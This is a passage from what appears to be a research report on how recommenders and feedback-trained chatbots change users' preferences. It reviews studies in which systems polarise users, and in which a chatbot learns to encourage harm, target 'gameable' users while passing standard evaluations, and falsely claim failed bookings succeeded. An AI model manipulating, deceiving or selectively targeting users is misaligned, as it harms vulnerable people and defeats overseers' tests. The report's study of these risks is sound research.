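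The middle stage can increase total clicks. Suppose the recommender has identified the strong left user after seven recommendations and has 23 left. If it shows only left-wing posts, it can expect 23 × 0.4 = 9.2 clicks. If it shows eight right-wing posts first, it can expect only 0.8 clicks from them. But if those posts raise the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts to the ceiling, 15 left-wing posts will then bring 11.25 clicks, for a total of about 12. An increase of roughly 8% per right-wing post would be enough to reach the ceiling. A myopic recommender would never show the right-wing posts, because the user clicks them with probability 0.1, compared with 0.4 for left-wing posts.

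The recommender used the same strategy with four users it hadn't been trained on, and retraining produced that strategy again each time. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has earned the most clicks per post. This alternative earned similar rewards while showing only a few polarising posts, all by chance. Training therefore repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though a much less harmful one earned almost as much reward. This suggests that, in this simulation, preventing the polarisation would have reduced clicks only slightly.

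The experiment can't show how likely such behaviour is on a real site, because the researchers built the opportunity into it. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy, so that the recommender wouldn't miss a rewarding strategy through poor learning. In the terms used earlier, the experiment shows that this kind of training reveals the incentive. A commercial system, with millions of items and much noisier data, might never find such a strategy.

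*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extended the idea to recommenders rewarded for polarising or depolarising simulated users. Sparr says the work doesn't show that anyone is doing this now. Such a recommender could still give an assessor an idea of how far anyone could push the users in a given simulation. A small shift caused by an ordinary recommender is more informative if a deliberate attempt could have produced a large one.

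### Separating optimised influence from side effects

A measured shift doesn't show whether the recommender gained from causing it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommender that assumes its users' tastes are fixed, and so can't plan to change them. It still influences its users when their tastes respond to what it shows. The assessor can distinguish this kind of side effect from influence that training has rewarded by training recommenders that differ in one respect and comparing their effects on the same users.

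The horizon is the easiest thing to vary. Carroll and colleagues trained their myopic and long-horizon recommenders in the same way, changing only γ. The distance was 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one. The difference, 4.88, is an estimate of how much extra change came from rewarding the recommender for later engagement. The remaining 3.70 came with the pursuit of immediate clicks.

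But a recommender with a long horizon may also give up clicks for reasons other than changing its users. It may first show a new user a varied selection to learn what they like, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did in the first quarter of the run. A myopic recommender has no incentive to do this. Better knowledge of the user might then lead to a stronger feed and a larger shift in tastes, even if changing tastes had never increased clicks.

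Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering suggests a stricter comparison. The assessor trains a second long-horizon recommender on simulated users whose preferences never respond to recommendations, then runs both recommenders on users whose preferences do respond. Both have the same incentive to explore, but only the first could have learned in training that changing users' preferences increases its reward.

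The earlier example shows how the comparisons work together. Cookery videos are always worth 0.6, while political rants gain value as the viewer watches them. The long-horizon recommenders have a horizon of ten rounds.

| Value of rants at the start | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, trained on viewers with fixed tastes | Cause of any growing taste for rants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shows cookery | Shows rants | Shows cookery | The recommender gives up clicks now to build the taste |
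| 0.7 | Shows rants | Shows rants | Shows rants | A side effect of showing what the viewer already prefers |

The assessor must also train both recommenders on the same records. Otherwise, a difference inherited from the data could look like the effect of a longer horizon. Zhu and colleagues tested several recommendation algorithms on simulated users who had rated every item, one at a time, before any recommendations, so the researchers knew which items each user had originally favoured. Algorithms that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of them on those favourites, and algorithms that took account of recent behaviour shifted preferences more. The effect was generally stronger when the training records came from a recommender that had manipulated users more.

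The share of clicks on favourites can also be misleading. If a new algorithm raises a user's total clicks from 100 to 130 and their clicks on original favourites from 60 to 65, the share falls from 60% to 50%, even though the user found more of what they originally liked.

Even a clear difference between the recommenders doesn't show that the influence is bad. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful content but whose users may find some elsewhere. The best recommendations are very different when the designer accounts for changing preferences. A recommender built to steer people away from harm would therefore fail a test that required it to behave the same way whether preferences were fixed or changing.

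### Real records and simulated people

Prediction is also difficult because earlier recommenders have already shaped real interaction data. A user who clicked on 50 football videos may love football or may have been shown little else. Carroll and colleagues' method can allow for this if the company has kept the slates it showed, but outside researchers often see only what people did. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) proposes a model of social media users for this situation, which averages over the recommendations they might have received. This makes the model less dependent on the hidden recommender, but it can't recover what a particular person saw.

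Researchers can also measure influence from public records, without simulation. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings to study how much effort users must make to show the system that their preferences have changed. The study describes a recommender that people already use, but a developer needs a prediction before launching a new one.

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate users. The largest such simulation covered in this report is by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* They had a language model write psychological profiles of Amazon customers from their real purchase histories. Agents based on these profiles, 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, then chose items from recommended lists over 15 cycles. After each cycle the researchers retrained the recommender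 on the new choices, and every few cycles the language model updated the profiles.

Yang and colleagues compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each item as a series of codes and recommend items by generating their codes. The generative recommenders generally kept showing each user a wider range of items and were slower to make different users' lists alike. But these measures describe what the recommenders showed, and a list can narrow while the person's tastes stay the same. The simulation also relies on the language model to predict how 15 cycles of toy recommendations would change someone, which Carroll and colleagues' method tries to learn from data. The simulated users must also choose an item every time, so they can't get bored and leave.

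Language models can also distort simulated users' preferences in less obvious ways. Designers often give each simulated user an activity trait meant to affect only how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that this trait also affected what users liked, and that the error carried over into measures of their satisfaction. An assessor who compared two recommenders on such users might mistake this error for an effect of the recommenders.

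Developers increasingly use simulators to train recommenders as well as to test them. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) builds one from logged data because feedback from live users is expensive. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicts how each person would respond to a possible recommendation and uses the prediction as the reward. Its system also adds each recommendation and response to the history it uses for later predictions. If training counts rewards from several steps ahead, the recommender could learn to influence people before it is used with any real users. Developers could at least look for this in the simulator by training another copy of the recommender on simulated users whose tastes don't change in response to recommendations.

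Developers can test any simulator on a retired recommender. They leave that recommender's records out of the training data, simulate it, and compare the simulated choices with users' actual choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that success in predicting behaviour can justify some confidence in the predicted preferences. The test is most useful if the retired recommender differed substantially from the others, because a new recommender may take users further from the data than any earlier one did.

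## Deciding which changes in users are unwanted

Developers who know how much a recommender changes its users still have to decide whether those changes are bad. Suppose a woman who knows little about politics and votes for one party without much enthusiasm starts using a news app in January. By December she can explain the main bills before parliament, but she also despises people who vote for the other party. The same articles probably caused both changes. Whether either change is unwanted depends on what the developers compare it with.

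### Her preferences at the start

The simplest standard is what she wanted in January. The app had not yet influenced her, so it can't have shaped the standard in its favour. People sometimes ask for their earlier preferences to take priority. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. There is a good case for holding her to the first instruction, since she gave it to guard against requests like the second.

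But by this standard, the reader's new knowledge counts against the app as much as her new contempt, because in January she wanted to read about football. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" standard. A recommender trained only to stay close to them would act to stop people's tastes from changing.

### The course she would have taken without the app

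It is fairer to compare how she changed with how she would have changed without the app, but "without the app" can mean several things. The invented scores below run from 0 to 10. Over the year, her partisanship rose from 3 to 6 and her knowledge from 4 to 7.

| What she would have had instead | Partisanship in December | Knowledge in December | Apparent effect of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random feed | 3 | 4 | Much more partisan, much better informed |
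| A chronological feed from accounts she follows | 7 | 5 | Slightly less partisan, better informed |
| A competitor's app | 6 | 7 | None |
| No platform, only a newspaper | 4 | 8 | More partisan, slightly worse informed |

The app and the reader are the same in every row, but depending on the row they choose, the developers could report that the app polarised her, calmed her down or made no difference. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers have used all four comparisons, with the chronological feed perhaps the most common.

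In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how people's preferences would develop if they could take in everything available and choose for themselves. Nobody can collect data on that, so they used a random feed, which removes the recommender's control over what people see. But a random feed still reflects whatever is on the site. If two thirds of the site's political posts favour one party, about two thirds of those in the feed will too. Also, few people would use a random feed for a year.

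The company could switch to a chronological feed, but that feed would depend on the accounts the reader follows, some of which the app may have suggested, and would give the most space to whoever posts most often. Comparing the app with a competitor helps someone choosing between the two, but if every news app makes its readers more partisan, none of them will look at fault. Comparing the app with no platform captures its whole effect, including the hours the reader spends on it and what her friends post, so the developers can't tell from this comparison whether their ranking of articles is to blame.

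The developers should therefore choose the alternative that fits their decision. If they are considering replacing the ranking with a chronological feed, they should compare the app with that feed, even though this makes the app look better here. To claim publicly that the app is harmless, they also need the comparison with no platform. A change that appears in every comparison is much safer to report than one that appears in only one, and neither of her changes in the table appears in all of them.

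The choice is also hard in theory. One example in the 2024 paper is a recommender that can show ordinary news or clickbait. To define its influence, Carroll and colleagues had to decide which counts as doing nothing. They chose ordinary news because a site ranked by upvotes would show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

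Even a well-chosen baseline may not be good for the user. If the reader would otherwise have joined a conspiracy group, an app that led her away from it would move her far from the baseline. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are designed to move people away from their baselines.

### Her wishes about her own preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that baselines and causal analysis don't show whether people welcome a change. A baseline might show that the app caused the reader's interest in politics, but not whether she is glad of it. To find that out, the developers need to know her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film, or dislike exercise, and wish they didn't.

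Ashton and Franklin distinguish these attitudes from wishes about the future, which they call conative preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he or she misses out on dishes that contain them. But someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. People also have preferences about what causes them to change. They usually like changing through their own study and experience, and dislike someone else changing them without permission.

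Suppose the reader would have said in January that she wished she cared about politics, that she would rather learn from long reports than from furious video clips, and that she hoped never to become like her uncle, who can't sit at a table with the other party's voters. By this standard, she wanted the knowledge she gained but not the contempt. If the app taught her mainly through the clips, she could also object to the method. Neither her initial preferences nor any of the baselines would let us make these distinctions. An app that kept showing her football because she clicked on it would also fail her, since Ashton and Franklin count it as a harm when a recommender stops people from becoming who they want to be. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible preference changes from manipulation.

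Ashton and Franklin suggest two ways to learn these wishes. A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone could ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and ask whether they are right. If a user says no, the recommender can treat the clicks behind that inference as an anomaly.

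Asking permission works better for films than for news. One article hardly changes anyone, and the reader's contempt grew over hundreds of them, so there was never an obvious moment to ask. Her answers may also be unreliable, because people misreport their preferences and respond to the wording of questions. And her wishes may conflict. If learning about politics tends to make people take sides, she can't gain all the knowledge she wants without becoming more partisan, and we can't tell from her wishes in January how much contempt she would accept in exchange for that knowledge.

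Meta-preferences also change, though more slowly than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness can change the wish itself. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could exploit this by first changing users' meta-preferences so that users want every later change. They don't know how easy that would be. Developers can reduce the risk by recording people's wishes before they use the product, but this brings back Alice's problem, because people can have good reasons to revise their wishes.

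### Her approval afterwards

The developers could instead wait and ask the reader in December. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The advantage of waiting is that by December the reader knows what it is like to follow politics, which she could only guess at in January.

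But she now approves of her contempt too, because she thinks she has finally seen the other party for what it is. Successful manipulation often produces this kind of approval, so the test is least reliable in the cases where developers most need it. In a variant of Alice's story, her assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than repeatedly urging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

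The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore proposed that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. The reader's knowledge would probably pass this test, but her contempt would fail because she would have rejected it in January. If the same articles caused both changes, she would have to judge the changes together. The test also excludes some good changes, such as learning to love music that once sounded like noise, if the person would have refused the lessons.

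### A reward function that changes with the person

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues turns standards like these into objectives for training an AI system. The usual model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. The transition rule is

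T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ after action a. They call the model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

The same action can earn different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it. If no policy is best according to every version the person could become, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose whose evaluations count. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't avoid this choice, because it either leaves open whose evaluations count or implicitly assumes that each moment should be judged by the person as they are at that moment.

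In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The rewards per step are:

| Who evaluates | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the system acts three times. Three ways of adding up the rewards give different answers:

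- **Real-time reward** uses Bob's views at each step. Doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him.
- **Final reward** uses Bob's views at the end for every step. Doing nothing earns 30 and converting him earns 300, because the Bob who objected no longer has a say.
- **Initial reward** uses his original views throughout. Doing nothing earns 30 and converting him earns −300, so the system leaves him alone.

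Under real-time reward, a stronger objection from the original Bob would only delay the point at which converting him yields more total reward than leaving him unconverted. If he scored the conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, that point would still come at the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

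Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone's original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while their changed self scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction, and a system that never influences the person earns 15 over three steps. But a system that influences the person twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores both actions higher.

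### Whose preferences current methods use

Developers who assume that preferences are fixed still choose an evaluator, without noticing, through the way they collect feedback. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximises something like real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot raters usually judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them, so their ratings resemble final reward. Developers could also learn a user's preferences once and then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations with that user, which is close to initial reward. If the user of a therapy chatbot endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking when the developers asked, the chatbot might keep encouraging that thinking.

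Carroll and colleagues present these matches as informal. Many raters judge conversations they took no part in, and a reward model combines ratings from many people in different states of mind. A real system therefore probably mixes several evaluators in a way nobody chose, which is hardly more reassuring than an exact match to one of them.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a rule for deciding whose evaluations the system should maximise. The table applies them to Bob over three steps.

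| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts him | Rewards creating a person who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Can lock in early views, good or bad |
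| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have been without the system | Left alone | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter the natural course | Left alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Left alone | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
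| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, first keeps only the policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. From these, it then picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Pettigrew's before-and-after test is similar, but applies to a single nudge.

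Most of these notions leave Bob alone, but they do less well in other cases. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories for ever and converting him again if he recovers. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Initial reward and natural shifts reward both favour pushing him into poetry, because they count his ambition but not the misery that follows. So using a person's original preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave those preferences alone.

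As with actor-critic designs, a recommender can look myopic without being so. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a predictor on data collected with its latest version, and its errors are small enough, the recommender will converge on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

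The two most cautious notions avoid the bad outcomes for Bob and the poet by having the system do nothing. Constrained real-time reward recommends inaction in all five of the examples that the paper compares in full, and ParetoUD does so in four. ParetoUD can allow influence when all versions of the user agree that it is better than inaction. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

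Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion they compare either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, and they chose the rewards themselves. The comparison therefore can't show how often a notion would fail in a real product, but one counterexample is enough to show that a notion isn't safe in every case.

Carroll and colleagues' most persuasive argument applies the rewards and transitions from Bob's case to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she hates being nudged. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Any formula that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat Bob and Diana alike, so someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana must base that judgement on other information. Critics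 could reply that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases different, such as people's wishes about their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would help to let reward functions evaluate changes in the person directly, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant.

### Whether removing the incentive avoids the choice

Another response, developed by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt in 2022, is to stop rewarding the system for changing people, so that designers needn't rank a person's preferences. It is often easier to say what a system shouldn't be rewarded for than what kind of person a user should become. This approach also targets the most worrying cases, since a system that searches for ways to change people may find whatever works on each of them.

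According to Carroll and colleagues, the approach assumes that accidental side effects are generally less harmful than influence the system has an incentive to exert. That often seems reasonable, but they note that the assumption appears to fail in Farquhar and his co-authors' own simulated recommender. They therefore define an incentive for influence more broadly than the instrumental control incentive. An objective creates one if every policy that best achieves it makes the person change differently than they would if the system did nothing, even when that difference itself brings no reward.

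Ignoring changes in users can also remove a reason for restraint. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines get more engagement at first but leave readers disillusioned with the site. A long-horizon recommender that maximises real-time reward mostly avoids clickbait, because disillusioned readers produce less reward. Initial reward and natural shifts reward both favour clickbait, because they are calculated as if readers still trusted the site as they did before.

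Some value judgements remain even if the approach works. The designers of the news app have to decide which changes it may profit from. If they exclude both knowledge and partisanship, the app has no incentive to teach the reader anything that will change what she reads later. If they exclude only partisanship, they have judged it to be a worse change than knowledge. They also have to choose a version of the reader whose reactions still count, such as the reader as she was in January or as she would have been without the app. Finally, they have to decide how much accidental change to accept, and whether to measure it against a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no platform at all.

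## Training a chatbot on user feedback to see what it learns

The most direct test of a training signal is to train a model on it and compare the model before and after. Williams and colleagues ran this test in 2024 with simulated users, because repeatedly releasing the chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

### The simulated users and their ratings

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for conversations in 28 settings, such as smoking, gambling and flight booking. The settings fell into four groups:

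- **Therapy:** a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking or stealing, and is tempted to give in to it.
- **Booking:** a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a hotel. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that.
- **Advice:** a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, then decides, and the decision affects their later ratings.
- **Politics:** a user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own views.

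In most conversations a second copy of the Llama model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current chatbot talks to a new set of simulated users.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. The researchers count the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

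The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one. Safety training had left few harmful replies for this process to strengthen, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, sometimes with practical tips |
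| Booking | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | A user who goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to stop anyone from noticing.

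Not all of these results show influence on users. The therapy and politics users already wanted something, and the chatbot learned to approve of it. In the booking conversations, it learned to create a false belief. The advice conversations come closest to the causal path that worries a design reviewer, because the reply changes what the user does, and that raises later ratings. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values. Their experiments are good evidence that training on feedback can teach deception and harmful encouragement, but much weaker evidence that it teaches a chatbot to reshape what people want.

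### Singling out the gameable users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest help. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed these "gameable" users with others who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

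To see why the ratings favour this policy, suppose 98 of 100 users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the other two rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9.

| Policy | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the two gameable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

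If the chatbot never confuses the two groups, the targeted policy scores highest, however small the minority is. If it sometimes confuses them, the policy's advantage shrinks. Encouraging a gameable user gains 5 points, but encouraging anyone else loses 6, so encouragement raises the expected score only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. When 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 59 times as common among them as among the rest to give the chatbot that much confidence.

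The main experiment supplied a strong cue, since the chatbot saw notes that described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on it. To find out whether it needed such an obvious hint, the researchers tried other versions:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to take more care.
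- **Subtle differences.** Without notes, and with only slight differences between the users' messages, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but managed it over two turns.
- **Identical openings.** The chatbot could learn who was gameable only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

The colour result is the most worrying, because it means a chatbot can target people by a trait that no reviewer would think to check. But half the users in these versions were gameable. With that share and the ratings in the invented example, a cue needs to be only 1.2 times as common among gameable users for encouragement to earn a higher average rating. The extra versions therefore show that the cue can be arbitrary or can emerge during a conversation, but they don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from faint signs.

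### Why standard tests barely moved

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbots three public tests. The first checks whether a chatbot gives in when a quiz question comes with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The second checks whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths is kinder when the user claims to like the work. The third measures how toxic its sentence completions are. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user in training had been gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

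Targeting can't explain all of this, because the chatbots trained only on gameable users had no other users to treat differently. The tests also covered the wrong behaviour, since a chatbot that has learned to support a gambler's next bet may still correct his factual errors, such as naming the wrong capital of Australia.

When a chatbot targets particular users, even a test on the right subject can miss the harm. A chatbot that harms every gameable user and nobody else harms about ten people in a random sample of 500. It may harm none if the test prompts leave out the cue it uses to identify those users. Average satisfaction is even more misleading. In the invented example, it rises from 7.92 to 8.02 when the chatbot starts targeting people.

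The check therefore has to use conversations like those in training, with whatever the chatbot normally knows about the user. A developer can set aside some conversation openings before training, run both versions of the model on them, and compare the results for each group of users as well as overall. Writing pairs of users who differ only in a suspected cue also helps. Williams and colleagues did this in one illustration, where the same chatbot gave the two users opposite advice.

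A person or a model then has to judge the replies. GPT-4o-mini, which Williams and colleagues used as a judge, recognised open encouragement of harm in the therapy and politics conversations. It often missed subtler tactics, such as leaving out a risk or casting doubt on a trip. Outside testers usually don't have the training conversations and may never find the cue.

Harmful behaviour can spread beyond the conversations where a chatbot learned it, even if its score doesn't change. The trained chatbots behaved the same way in settings they hadn't seen, and some carried the behaviour into a different kind of conversation. One trained only on the advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings.

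### Larger models and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased substantially in these too. They spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma, so the results may understate what these models could learn. All the models tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading chatbots, which could be better both at refusing and at working out which users are gameable.

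The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which should strengthen the incentive, but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, which became unstable over longer conversations. The result is therefore little evidence about the incentive itself, since a model trained with a better method might learn a slow tactic that this one couldn't.

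### Whether the simulated users were too easy to exploit

The main objection to the study is that the researchers built the simulated users to be exploitable. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice conversations the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Under these conditions, the chatbot could hardly have got higher ratings by being honest.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that a small minority of real users with similar feedback would be enough. They expect such feedback because people like to hear that they are right, often rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may also reward harmful replies on purpose.

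The reply works best for the booking conversations, which don't depend on a vulnerable minority, because anyone who can't see the failed tool call might thank the chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist. For therapy, the small minority must also reward harmful replies consistently, and the chatbot must have a strong enough cue to identify its members, both of which the simulation guaranteed.

Who gives feedback also matters. The researchers kept only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If they selected from all users together, a 2% minority with the highest ratings could supply almost a third of those examples. Real feedback may be just as lopsided, because so few people give any. Han and colleagues found that hearts from Meta's users tended to cluster in a few areas, including bonding with the AI and personal writing. People who are attached to a chatbot may therefore influence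 its training far out of proportion to their numbers, but neither study measured how many of them would reward harm.

### Human raters who could not check the answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, although the raters were paid evaluators rather than users. The study used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

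The researchers trained the story model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since evaluators tended to write a few simple tests of their own. 35 evaluators judged story answers in three minutes each, and ten students judged programs in ten minutes each. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

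| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, although hardly more were correct. The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazy. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often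 when they were wrong, so the effect came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that serious bugs may explain much of the effect. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct, and the story model couldn't learn to give correct answers.

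Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where they affected roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

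Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they point out that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They also defend hiding the story from the reward model, arguing that real reviewers don't have time to check long documents.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model, since users often can't check a chatbot's answers either, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. A chatbot that can't know the answer can only win more approval by becoming more persuasive, while telling the truth may be easier for one that can. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when neither the chatbot nor its rater can tell what is true. It doesn't show that ordinary training on annotators' ratings makes chatbots misleading.

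Wen and colleagues' study also gives less support to the simulated experiments than it once seemed to. Williams and colleagues had cited its results with human evaluators as making their own more credible. They reasoned that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and so can't target their weaknesses. Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulated study with Marcus Williams, later worked on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiments. He and his co-authors still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that those experiments show how often models learn to do so.

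### How a small preference for agreement grows

If people like agreement slightly more than correction, that is enough to produce sycophancy, even without a vulnerable minority or a hidden error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found this preference among human raters. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites the study as evidence that annotators choose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates.

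Suppose users often make a factual mistake, and a chatbot goes along with it in 20% of its replies. Users give a thumbs up to 60% of the replies that agree with them and 50% of those that correct them. In each round, the developers train the chatbot to imitate only the replies that got a thumbs up. After one round, the share of agreeing replies is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

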